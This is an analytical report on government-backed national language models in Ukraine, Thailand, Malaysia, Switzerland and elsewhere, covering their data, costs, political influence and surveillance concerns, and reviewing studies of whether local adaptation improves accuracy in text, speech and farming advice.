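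The developers are adapting Google's Gemma, which the ministry chose after comparing it with models from Mistral and OpenAI. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) names Gemma 3 as the base, but Ekonomichna Pravda's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027 року* names Gemma 4. Both could be right if the team changed versions between its small trial model and the main one.

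**Data.** The team is collecting text from about 90 state bodies, research institutions, universities and media companies. The state archives have supplied more than 10 terabytes, though some of the material is still on paper. Much of the digital material is probably page images, which take up far more space than the text on them. If a scanned page takes one megabyte and holds 2,000 characters, 10 terabytes would yield about 40 gigabytes of text, roughly a third the size of Maliuk, an open Ukrainian corpus that the team also uses.

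The Ministry of Digital Transformation's public call for data, *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence* (2026), offered contributors credit in a final report and legal terms under which their texts would be "used exclusively to strengthen Ukrainian AI". It mentioned no payment. The promise of exclusive use is hard to reconcile with the plan, reported by InternetUA, to publish the project's datasets openly, since foreign companies could then train on them too.

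Ukraine first promised a version of its AI model by December 2025, and then a public beta in late spring 2026. In March, 136,090 people voted on the model's name in the government's Diia app, and Siaivo ("radiance") won, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Siaivo* (2026). The beta did not appear that spring. In June, Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* ("Siaivo did not rise on schedule") reported that the team was still finishing a trial model with 4 billion parameters, intended to let it practice training and testing before a much more expensive run.

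The developers then aimed for mid-November. In August the minister, Oksana Ferchuk, gave a new schedule, with a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027. On 9 November the project was still recruiting volunteers to check machine-read archive pages against the scans (InternetUA, *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»*, 2026), so some of the data was not yet ready.

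Ukraine can run a capable model on its own servers without waiting for Siaivo. INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, has released two generations of Ukrainian models, the second in sizes up to 27 billion parameters. InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) reports that INSAIT's models and an unadapted Gemma 4 were among the leaders in August in the ministry's own ranking of how well models handle Ukrainian. The partnership with Kyivstar can add archive text that nobody else has and give the state more say over how the model answers.

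### Thailand's donated text and Malaysia's private model

Thailand's government pays for ThaiLLM through a public fund for the digital economy. The Big Data Institute, a state agency, coordinates the work with research bodies and two associations of AI businesses and specialists. GovInsider's *Thai government to launch local-language LLM this September* cites a Thai newspaper's report that the budget had fallen by 20% to about 90 million baht (S$3.6 million). That is about 5% of what Singapore set aside for SEA-LION and its sister models.

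On 21 January 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with Nation Group, its first formal agreement with a media organisation for the project. Nation Group supplies news, analysis and background on public policy, which will also help build a national "data bank" for AI. The Nation's *BDI, Nation Group back ThaiLLM to boost digital sovereignty* (2026) mentions no payment and no right to withdraw articles, both of which Norwegian publishers have. Nation Group owns the newspaper, so this is the company's own account of its deal.

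According to The Phuket News, public bodies have also given text, including the National Library, the National Research Council and the Office of the Council of State, which advises the government on law. The project has released models with 8 and 30 billion parameters as a common base for other Thai developers. Interested developers include SCB 10X and KBTG, which both belong to banking groups. The state therefore pays for the shared base models and leaves much of the finished product to companies. According to The Nation's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* (2026), ThaiLLM runs on a national supercomputer, so agencies can use it without sending their data abroad.

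In Malaysia, a company controls much more. YTL, an infrastructure and technology conglomerate, developed a model called ILMU with Universiti Malaya and launched it in August 2025. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* reports that YTL built the model from scratch, using government material, educational material and text licensed in Malaysia, and keeps all the training data in the country. The report calls Malaysia the only country in the region to have built a model this way, overlooking the first version of SEA-LION.

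Fulcrum argues that ILMU offers the most sovereignty because a foreign developer cannot disrupt it by changing a licence. This protects YTL, but the public still depends on the company, which could raise its prices, neglect Malaysia's smaller languages or sell the business. Ukraine, by contrast, expects to receive its model outright.

### Apertus, a public model trained from scratch

Switzerland paid for the development of Apertus, a model trained from scratch. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The training text covers more than 1,800 languages, and the Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, including commercial products.

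The developers documented the training data and published the tools for rebuilding it, so outsiders can check what went in. They used publicly available text and left out websites that blocked AI crawlers, including copies saved before the block. If a newspaper blocked crawlers in 2024, for example, the team also removed its pages that an archive had saved in 2018.

The Swiss approach is stricter than what most developers do, but it gives rights holders less than Norway's agreement does. Rights holders aren't paid, and an author has to know about the opt-out and control the website to use it. Even then, copies of the text on other sites can end up in the training data. However, the Swiss approach covers the whole training set, while Norway's agreement doesn't cover whatever Google used to train Gemma.

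The cost of computing can be estimated roughly. The larger model learned from about 15 trillion tokens, and the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is 50 times the figure for Latam-GPT's further training. On equally efficient chips, that much computing would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $13 million at $3 per chip-hour. The estimate excludes salaries, failed runs and the smaller model. AI Singapore adapted both sizes of SEA-LION 4.8 with about 13,000 chip-hours, so a country pays several hundred times as much for computing to build its own base model as to adapt an existing one.

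The first Apertus was well behind the leading models. A national model needs regular replacement, and the Swiss institutions have so far kept releasing new versions, with 1.1 in June 2026 and 1.5 on 24 July. Other countries benefit without paying. AI Singapore, for example, built one edition of SEA-LION on Apertus.

### What European governments spend, and why

Spending on language resources varies far more than population does. The first two columns of figures come from Kayser-Bril, and the last shows them divided by current population.

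| Country | Spending | Per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | National text corpus, since 2002 | about €30,000 | half a cent |
| Estonia | Language resources | almost €1 million | €0.70 |
| Lithuania | Language resources | almost €10 million | €3.40 |
| Spain | €1 billion over five years | €200 million | €4 |

The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Slovakia's covers one corpus and Spain's covers a broad industrial plan. Spain's figure is also the amount it had allocated in 2022, and it may not have spent all of it.

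The motives are commercial and political as well as linguistic. Kayser-Bril writes that Spain openly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America, while Latam-GPT's organisers want the region to have its own technology. He suggests that Spain's support for Catalan, Basque, Galician and Valencian may also be a way to outdo regional governments that lean towards independence. In January 2026 the head of Serbia's online government services announced a national model, describing it as an instrument of "state sovereignty".

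Thailand's digital ministry gives more practical reasons, including lower long-term costs and safer handling of sensitive data (Thailand.go.th, *MDES Accelerates ThaiLLM Development to Power Homegrown AI and Boost Digital GDP*). Ukraine's reasons are the most urgent. Komarov said that its armed forces are the biggest users of Ukrainian AI and cannot run their computing abroad (Reuters, *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar*, 2026).

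### Dependence on foreign models and chips

A government that relies on a foreign AI service can suddenly lose access to it. In *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*, Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026) report that Ukraine hardened its policy after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut access to powerful models. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities were considering curbs on their country's best models, which dominate the open-weight market.

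Roman Kyslyi, the Ukrainian ministry's chief AI officer, says that a model's origin matters less than where it runs. Ukraine will take a model from any provider that lets it run the model on Ukraine's own servers. The assistant in the Diia app does not meet that standard yet. It uses Gemini, which Google supplies to Ukraine for free and runs remotely, so the ministry strips personal data from each query. Kyslyi calls this an interim solution.

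A country that runs a downloaded model can keep using it even if the supplier shuts off its service. But the country would still depend on new open releases, as AI Singapore does. If the United States and China both restricted those releases, it could be left with weaker base models such as Apertus.

Chips are harder to replace than models. YTL worked with NVIDIA on ILMU, and Ukraine is planning a state "AI Factory" with the same company, as Shevchenko (2026) reports in *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*. The chips a country already has will keep working after a dispute, which would give it a few years to adjust. But buying enough of them is expensive, and for a country that adapts an open model, the data centre accounts for most of the cost of independence. The first phase of Kyivstar's plan for domestic computing needs 3 to 5 megawatts and tens of millions of dollars, several times the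 likely cost of Siaivo.

Governments also have some control over foreign products through law. In early 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because it let users make sexualised images of women and children without consent. They lifted the bans after xAI added restrictions. The three governments got a foreign product changed without having to replace it with their own, although Fulcrum presents the episode as a warning about dependence.

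### A state's influence over what a model says

Danylo Tsvok, Kyslyi's predecessor, told RBC-Ukraine in *AI with Ukrainian DNA* that Ukraine's model should be "pro-Ukrainian" and leave no doubt about Crimea or the causes of the war in the east. He said that Russia was trying to poison the models on the market and that Ukraine needed "our own primary source of truth".

Part of this is reasonable. Russian-language text is more plentiful online than Ukrainian text, so general models absorb more Russian propaganda, and Kyslyi expects good Ukrainian data to reduce its share. On Crimea, the answer the ministry wants is also correct under international law, so a model that treated the matter as open would be less accurate.

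But the same methods could teach a model to defend the government's record on corruption or conscription. Governments have long used language policy for their own ends. Kayser-Bril gives the example of Moscow, which imposed Cyrillic on Soviet languages in the 1930s because it regarded other scripts as seditious. The problem may be harder in Thailand than in Ukraine, since Thai law makes it a crime to insult the monarchy, and developers there have good reason to keep a model from discussing the monarchy frankly.

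One reply is that every model reflects somebody's choices, and an elected government has a better claim to make them than a company in California. But adults can switch between companies' chatbots. One planned use of Siaivo is as a tutor in Mriia, Ukraine's education app, where pupils would have less choice.

As a safeguard, Ukraine has more than 70 experts assess the model on language, history, ethics and technical quality. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* calls their structure independent, though the ministry and Kyivstar recruited for it. The ministry's call for experts, *Looking for data and experts to develop the Ukrainian Large Language Model* (2025), sought both human rights defenders and specialists in countering propaganda, who might well disagree about how the model should answer a sensitive question.

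Open weights are probably the better safeguard, because critics can test the model without the ministry's permission. They could ask Siaivo and the unmodified Gemma the same political questions, including ones that embarrass Kyiv. If Siaivo corrected falsehoods about Crimea but still gave a full account of Ukrainian corruption scandals, the fear of state bias would look exaggerated. The test would not cover instructions or filters an agency adds when it builds the model into an app, so the government would have to publish those too.

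### Minorities who fear surveillance

Some people have reasons not to want computers to understand their language, though most of these partnerships assume that they do. Kayser-Bril reports that a model fluent in Romani, developed without government funding, has raised fears of eavesdropping and heavier policing of Roma. He adds, perhaps not entirely seriously, that the people who filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with gibberish may have made the island safer by spoiling the data for foreign intelligence services.

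Police who want to follow thousands of phone calls in a small language need many hours of work from interpreters, who may be hard to find or unwilling to help. This now gives speakers some protection, which could disappear if a speech recogniser transcribed the calls and a text model searched them for very little money.

Supporters of language technology can reply that staying out of it offers only weak protection. Large developers already collect whatever text and audio they find on the web, and an intelligence service can commission its own recordings. Speakers would also go without translation in hospitals and courts. Inaccurate speech recognition can itself be dangerous. The best recognisers in India's tests got more than half the words wrong in Konkani and Santali, and errors on that scale could make an innocent conversation look suspicious.

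Those are reasons for a community to consider taking part, but they don't entitle an outside developer to decide for it. Community licences such as Te Hiku Media's can forbid surveillance, but they bind only those who accept them, and a police force using a general model may never have to accept one. Strict legal limits on interception would protect Roma better, whichever model the police used. Roma live in many countries and have no single body that could grant or refuse permission for all of them. A project would therefore have to consult the communities whose speech it records and let them decide which recordings to release.

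## Does local adaptation make models more reliable?

Control over a model is worth less if the model is no better than one that anyone can already use. Most evidence on whether adaptation helps comes from single projects, and often from the people who built the model. Three studies have tested many models across several languages, but each measured something different: knowledge of a country, the difference between answers in two languages, and accuracy in transcribing speech.

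### Exam questions in six languages

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 787 multiple-choice questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and most were about history, customs or society. Eight of the models are "sovereign" by the team's broad definition, which includes commercial models from France, China and Korea. Two of the eight are adaptations of Llama 3, one for Thai (Typhoon) and one for the Nordic languages. The other two models, GPT-4o and the original Llama 3, are general models included for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the ten models.

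| Model | Parameters | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | undisclosed | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.0 |
| HyperClovaX (Korea) | undisclosed | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2 (China) | 72 billion | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 (US) | 8 billion | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Typhoon (Thailand) | 8 billion | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic Llama 3 (Sweden) | 8 billion | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

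GPT-4o beat HyperClovaX by 15.87 points in Korean and Typhoon by 26.87 points in Thai. Among the sovereign models, only Qwen came first in its home language. But HyperClovaX came second in Korean, 14 points ahead of the next model, so its Korean training probably helped.

GPT-4o's lead over Typhoon is weak evidence about adaptation, because Typhoon is small enough to run on a single modest chip and GPT-4o is presumably far larger. It is more informative to compare Typhoon with its base model, Llama 3. Typhoon answered about three fewer of 227 Thai questions correctly than Llama 3 did, and the Nordic model answered one fewer of 101 Norwegian questions correctly than its base model. Neither adapted model gained measurable knowledge of its region, and the Nordic model's accuracy in Korean and Thai fell to roughly the level of guessing.

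Chae and colleagues also recruited 15 native speakers, two or three from each country, to rate answers about local customs from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The Thai judges gave Llama 3 the lowest possible score for fluency, 1.0, but gave Typhoon 3.0 and GPT-4o 4.0. Adaptation had made Typhoon's Thai passable, a benefit the exam did not detect, but had not improved its knowledge of Thailand. The Nordic model, by contrast, scored 1.3 for fluency in Norwegian, half of Llama 3's score.

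Small differences in score mean little with so few judges. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o scored 4.3. With three judges and one novel, that gap equals a one-point difference from one judge. The judges' comments are sometimes more informative than their scores. They noted, for example, that Exaone, a Korean model, advised guests at a Korean wedding to wear traditional dress, which guests normally don't.

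The ten models averaged 77% in their home languages and 65% in the others. Even with no home advantage, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.108). The English questions were also the easiest, which favours the two American models in this comparison.

All ten models date from 2024, and later versions have replaced them. The results were going out of date even during the study. The Exaone model in the main test scored 44.8% in Korean. A version with four times as many parameters came out four months later and scored 75.2%, above HyperClovaX but below GPT-4o.

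The two models adapted from Llama 3 were also easier to misuse than Llama 3 itself, so a team that adapts a model needs to test its safety again.

### Local knowledge in the local language

A model may answer a question about Polish customs badly in Polish because it lacks the fact or because its Polish is weak. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these causes in 13 languages with about 80 models. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions for each language. Native speakers checked that the local set requires knowledge of the country. The general set covers subjects that are the same everywhere. Each model answered both sets in the local language and in English.

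The local questions may simply be harder, so percentages from the two sets are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated an ability score θ for each model, question set and language, and a difficulty b for each question, from

P(correct answer) = 1 / [1 + exp(b − θ)].

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They assume that translation does not change a question's difficulty. They then calculated three gaps:

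LocalGap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)

GlobalGap = θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much better or worse the model handles the local language than English. Subtracting it from LocalGap leaves the local language's advantage specific to local subjects.

Bielik, a Polish model, has a LocalGap of +0.75 and a GlobalGap of −0.41, so its KnowledgeGap is

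0.75 − (−0.41) = 1.16.

If Bielik answered 60% of each set correctly in English, and all questions in a set were equally difficult, then in Polish it would answer about 50% of the general set and 76% of the Polish set correctly. Its score on the general set would fall because its Polish is weaker than its English. If that weakness had affected both sets equally, its score on the Polish set would also have fallen to 50%. The KnowledgeGap of 1.16 corresponds to the difference between 50% and 76%. The Polish set has only 75 questions, so the rise from 60% to 76% would be 12 questions.

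The table gives the results for all five adapted models. "Difference" is how far each result is above or below the average for general models in the same language.

| Model | Language | LocalGap | Difference | KnowledgeGap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri | Greek | +0.39 | +0.65 | +0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi | Greek | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.94 | +0.44 |
| Bielik | Polish | +0.75 | +0.64 | +1.16 | +0.40 |
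| PersianMind | Persian | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 | Arabic | +0.31 | +0.36 | +0.54 | −0.16 |

LocalGap was higher than the general average in all five models, but KnowledgeGap was higher only in the three Greek and Polish models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation gave those three more local knowledge, and mainly improved the other two models' command of their languages.

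This doesn't show that any of the five is better than a general model, because each gap compares a model's answers in one language with its own answers in another. Suppose one model answers 55% of Polish questions correctly in Polish and 40% in English, and a second answers 85% in Polish and 88% in English. The first has a positive LocalGap and the second a negative one, but the second is better for a Polish user. A model's LocalGap can also rise because it gets worse in English, as sometimes happens with adapted models. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they published only gaps for these models, not scores, so it is unclear how their accuracy on Polish questions compares with Bielik's. They also compared the adapted models with an average of general models instead of with their own base models, so other differences between the models could explain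 part of the effect.

GlobalGap was negative in every language for all of the general models shown in the main results. It averaged −1.22 in Telugu and Nepali but −0.54 in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. The closed models handle languages other than English well enough that they usually answered local questions better in the local language than in English. With a weaker model, translating the question into English first can work better.

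Translation may explain part of KnowledgeGap. The general questions were originally written in English and the local ones in the local language. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the local ones, and both effects increase KnowledgeGap. Native speakers rated the English versions of the local questions, and the team removed the poor ones, but even a correct translation can lose a clue, such as the familiar name of a festival. Models may also have seen some of the original exam questions during training.

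### Speech recognition in 50 languages

The evidence that adaptation helps is much stronger for speech. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, published in November 2026, Husein Zolkepli of the Malaysian company Scicom fine-tuned 24 open models on 50 languages with little recorded speech. Each language had at most 1,000 short clips, and the average total was 98 minutes per language. The main measure was the character error rate on 25 other clips per language. Zolkepli capped this rate at 100% for each clip, so a model that got stuck repeating itself scored no worse than a complete failure on that clip.

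Every model improved, by 16.6 to 53.1 points. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Character errors before | Character errors after | Word errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual 7B | 29.7% | 9.5% | 35.2% |
| MMS | 30.6% | 11.0% | 39.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 50.3% | 13.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.8% | 16.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 59.3% | 16.6% | 47.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 66.6% | 25.7% | 63.9% |

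The best model in the study, MMS, still got about a third of the words wrong (a word error rate of 34.4%) after likely misspellings were corrected using statistics about which words follow each other. Zolkepli describes the output as a draft for someone to correct, which would suit an archive better than a telephone service.

Models with the same design and training clips but random starting weights ended at least 60 points behind the fine-tuned models, so nearly everything those models got right depended on what they had learned earlier from other languages. In 12 languages that none of the models officially supports, including Swiss German and Lule Sámi, every model had an error rate of at least 46% before fine-tuning, and the best reached 11.7% afterward.

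Zolkepli also froze parts of some models during training. One small Qwen model reached an error rate of 18.2% when fully trained, and 21.0% when its encoder was frozen and so learned nothing new about these languages. The encoder's general ability to process speech was already most of what the model needed. But Parakeet, an NVIDIA model, hardly improved with its encoder frozen.

Adaptation can help even with very little data. Training on 25 clips per language, about two and a half minutes of audio, cut the same Qwen model's error rate from 60.9% to 39.3%. Adding new recordings also helped much more than repeating the same ones. With about the same amount of training, the model did 9.7 points better after three passes over 1,000 clips per language than after 24 passes over 100.

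The small Qwen model did 2.8 points better on average when a separate copy was trained on each language than when one copy was trained on many languages together. Models that had first learned 40 of the languages did not learn the other ten any faster. A new project can therefore start from a good general recogniser instead of waiting for one adapted to neighbouring languages.

The test clips came from the same collections as the training clips, so the models might have learned the style of those recordings rather than the languages. Zolkepli checked this with FLEURS, the public test of read speech, but could use only Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona. Sixteen models had gained at least 5 points in these languages on his own clips, and the typical one kept 79% of that gain on FLEURS. Four models that already performed well in these languages did worse on FLEURS after fine-tuning.

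### What models lose when they learn a new language

Training the recognisers on the 50 languages made them less accurate on languages they already handled. The character error rate on English, Spanish, French and German rose for all 20 models in this comparison. The median increase was 5.7 percentage points and the smallest was 0.4, but one NVIDIA model's rate rose from 5% to 51%.

The loss also affects speech that mixes languages. In synthetic recordings of Gujarati, Burmese and Tajik with some English, the median model wrote 12% of the English words correctly in English before fine-tuning and 1% afterwards. After fine-tuning, it dropped the rest or spelled them in the other language's script. A bank or health service that tests only on single-language recordings would miss this fault.

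One way to limit the damage is to leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, called a low-rank adapter. With adapters equal to about 4% of the model's size, the small Qwen model learned the new languages almost as well and lost 4.3 points in the old ones instead of 9.4. But Whisper large-v3 lost slightly more with adapters than without them.

In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) trained only the outermost quarter of the layers of the text model Llama 2 7B on Javanese and Sundanese. Training only these layers came within 2% to 3% of the results from training the whole model and did not harm its performance in other languages. The layers nearest the input mattered most for understanding the new language, and those nearest the output mattered most for writing it. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the training examples were machine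 translations, so the method still needs testing on a current model with text by native speakers.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much base models already know. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compared models with different amounts of training in Japanese. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train on Japanese text added about the same number of points to scores on Japanese culture, whether a team had trained the model from scratch or adapted an existing one.

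Suppose a team adds 90 billion tokens of its language to a base model. If the model had already seen 10 billion, the total rises tenfold, and the score goes up by one full step. If it had seen 1,000 billion, the total rises by 9%, which is worth

log₁₀(1,090 / 1,000) = 0.04 steps.

The same data helps the first model about 27 times as much. This is consistent with SEA-LION's results, which improved greatly on a base model that was weak in Burmese and Tamil but only slightly on Gemma. It is also consistent with Mímir's controlled comparison, in which restricted Norwegian text helped new models much more than those built on Mistral. The rule is only approximate, because the amount of computing explains a little over half of the variation in Takase and Honda's scores, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

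Adapting an open model is much cheaper in practice than training one from scratch, because the team gets the model's mathematics and reasoning abilities without paying to train them. Takase and Honda conclude that adaptation has no cost advantage, even for cultural knowledge, but they count only the computing spent on Japanese.

Fine-tuning helped less in Zolkepli's experiment with Malay, a language that general models already transcribe well. He fine-tuned the recognisers on 60 hours of recordings from a Malaysian call centre and tested them on many kinds of public recordings. Whisper large-v3's character error rate fell from 8.9% to 6.0%, a drop of 2.9 points, compared with 37 points in the 50 scarcer languages. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's rate went from 8.6% to 8.7% overall, and fine-tuning raised it from 7.3% to 11.5% on the public test's telephone calls, which came from outside that call centre.

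In Takase and Honda's study, models' scores on subjects such as mathematics rose with the total computing used to train them rather than the share used for Japanese. A small adapted model will therefore usually score lower than a large general one on such questions, however good its local data are. On local knowledge, a small adapted model can score higher. Swallow, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted from Llama 3.1, scored 65.5 on a Japanese culture test, compared with 49.9 for a Qwen2.5 model four times its size.

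**The age and choice of the base model.** A recently released base model can still be weak in many languages. Nemotron 3 Nano, the base of the smaller SEA-LION 4.8, averaged only 8.3 out of 100 on the low-resource chains in the translation test by Skorobogat and colleagues. None of those chains used a Southeast Asian language, but a model that weak leaves a lot of room for improvement. A large gain from adaptation may therefore mean that the team should have started from a different model.

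**Data and training methods.** Teams that start from the same base model get very different results. Three of the Japanese models that Takase and Honda tested were adapted from versions of Qwen2.5 32B. The table shows each score before and after adaptation.

| Adapted model | Base | Japanese culture | Mathematics in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5 → 65.5 | 53.2 → 60.0 |
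| ABEJA | Qwen2.5 32B | 49.9 → 70.5 | 76.0 → 32.8 |
| ELYZA | Qwen2.5 32B | 49.9 → 61.7 | 76.0 → 69.2 |
| Bakeneko | Qwen2.5 32B | 48.4 → 51.2 | 82.4 → 84.0 |

Of the three models, ABEJA learned the most about Japan, but its score on mathematics problems in Japanese fell by more than half. It still solved 91% of the same problems in English, so it could still calculate. Its Japanese answers may no longer have followed the format the test required. Someone using it to work out a dose or a loan payment in Japanese would still need to know about the drop.

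More local text is not always better. In *EstLLM* (2026), a project to adapt general models to Estonian, continued pretraining on Estonian alone produced a model that scored lower on Estonian benchmarks than one trained on a mixture of languages. The other languages probably helped the second model keep general skills that the benchmarks also test. Human judges, however, had no clear preference between the two models. The project's methods also worked better on some base models than on others.

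Results may depend on who wrote the test. The Thai questions in Chae and colleagues' study came from SCBX, the company behind Typhoon, yet Typhoon still did no better than its base model. The Chinese questions came from a public benchmark that Alibaba uses to evaluate Qwen. Two Qwen models, one ten times the size of the other, both scored exactly 85.3% on them. This is odd because a larger model would be expected to do better on a test of knowledge. One possible reason is that both had seen similar questions in training.

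Zolkepli's test favoured models trained on his own collection. In 11 languages that Mozilla's Common Voice also covers, a model trained on Common Voice ended 3.5 points behind one trained on Zolkepli's collection, despite having three times as many clips. Training on both collections gave the best result.

An unfair baseline can distort a comparison as much as an unfair test. When Zolkepli set Whisper's language to Malay, it translated the English that speakers had mixed in, and its error rate was 14.9%. With automatic language detection, the rate was 8.9%. Using the first figure as the baseline would make fine-tuning appear to have helped three times as much as it did. The monsoon researchers' stronger baseline guards against this kind of mistake.

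### Tests against current models

Since Chae and colleagues' study, no cross-country research appears to have compared several current national models with the newest general ones on the same questions. The best recent comparisons each cover one project, and their results are mixed. General models clearly outperformed SEA-LION version 4 and, on most tests, Latam-GPT, but Indian speech recognisers often matched or beat Gemini.

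These results are nearly all averages, which are an incomplete guide to reliability because they don't show whether a model answers the same question consistently across languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on electrical and computer engineering exam questions in Persian and English. The best two got about 80% right, and none of the four did detectably better in one language than in the other. But for up to a fifth of the questions, a model was right in one language and wrong in the other.

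If a model scores 80% in both languages and a fifth of its answers are right in one language and wrong in the other, it gets only 70% of the questions right in both. Another 10% are right only in Persian and 10% only in English. Some of these differences probably have nothing to do with language, since a model can give different answers to the same question asked twice. The researchers asked each question only once in each language, so they could not separate the two causes. Engineering questions share formulas and technical terms across languages, so the results may not apply to questions about law or health. No one appears to have published this kind of check on an adapted model and its base model.

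Evidence about invented facts has the same limitation. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used a classifier to mark tokens in models' answers that it judged to be made up. It marked a consistently higher share of tokens in Danish and especially Icelandic than in English and German. In Danish, the share ranged from 7% to 17%, depending on the model. The classifier is less accurate in smaller languages and may mark correct text as invented, so the true difference could be smaller.

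The benchmark also counts how many answers contain at least one invented token. This is closer to what users care about, because one false date can spoil an answer. But it penalises languages whose words are split into many tokens, because each extra token is another chance for the classifier to wrongly flag an answer. Native speakers could correct for this by checking a sample of answers and counting false statements instead of tokens.

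These results show a problem that local adaptation might solve, but they do not show whether it does. Simula's tests of Norway's Borealis models come closest to answering that question. Health conversations were safer, but the two largest models were less resistant to false claims.

### Trials with users

Benchmarks can't show whether people make better decisions with an adapted model. Farming assistants have had the most field testing, but the published results mostly cover how people use the assistants and what they think of them.

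*Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that combines readings from sensors in a farmer's field with retrieved advice. In one message, it warned that soil moisture had fallen to 30%, too low for cotton, and advised watering by the next evening because no rain was expected. At each site, the researchers observed farmers for 15 days, gave them a dashboard for 15 days and then replaced it with the chatbot for another 15. Farmers had largely stopped using the dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot almost daily. The chatbot always came last, so familiarity with the project may partly explain its use, and 15 days is too short to tell whether interest would last. The trial was also too short to measure a harvest.

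In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) tested an assistant that retrieves official farming guidance, reuses answers that experts have already checked and has experts validate its advice. Thirty agricultural advisers and 36 maize farmers rated it highly, including for the crop losses they believed it would prevent. However, the figures on its compliance with policy came from simulations, and nobody measured yields.

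FarmerChat, an assistant from the development organisation Digital Green, has been used more widely. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* reports that 70% of farmers in a 2025 survey said they had applied the assistant's advice within 30 days. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure whether the advice was correct. Digital Green also mentions no comparison with farmers who lacked the app.

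Two randomised trials listed in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry could provide better evidence, but their results are not out yet. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a study of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that runs until March 2027. The study will measure farmers' knowledge, use of new methods, productivity and income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a trial in 317 villages that runs until the end of 2027 and will also measure food security and anxiety about technology.

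J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a third project, which is still a pilot and runs in Kenya until January 2027. It randomly assigns local agricultural entrepreneurs, along with the farmers they serve, to use an AI service or carry on as usual. The service gives advice and helps coordinate farmers' dealings with the entrepreneurs. The planned full trial will add a group that gets only the advice, to show how much of any benefit comes from the advice.

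The published descriptions of these trials mention no group that gets an unadapted general model. The trials can therefore show whether an assistant helps farmers, but not how much of the benefit comes from local data. To measure that, researchers could give one group of villages a locally adapted version of an app and another group the same app without the adaptation. Agronomists could then check a sample of the answers without knowing which version produced each one. Comparing harvests would require many more villages, because weather and pests vary so much from farm to farm.
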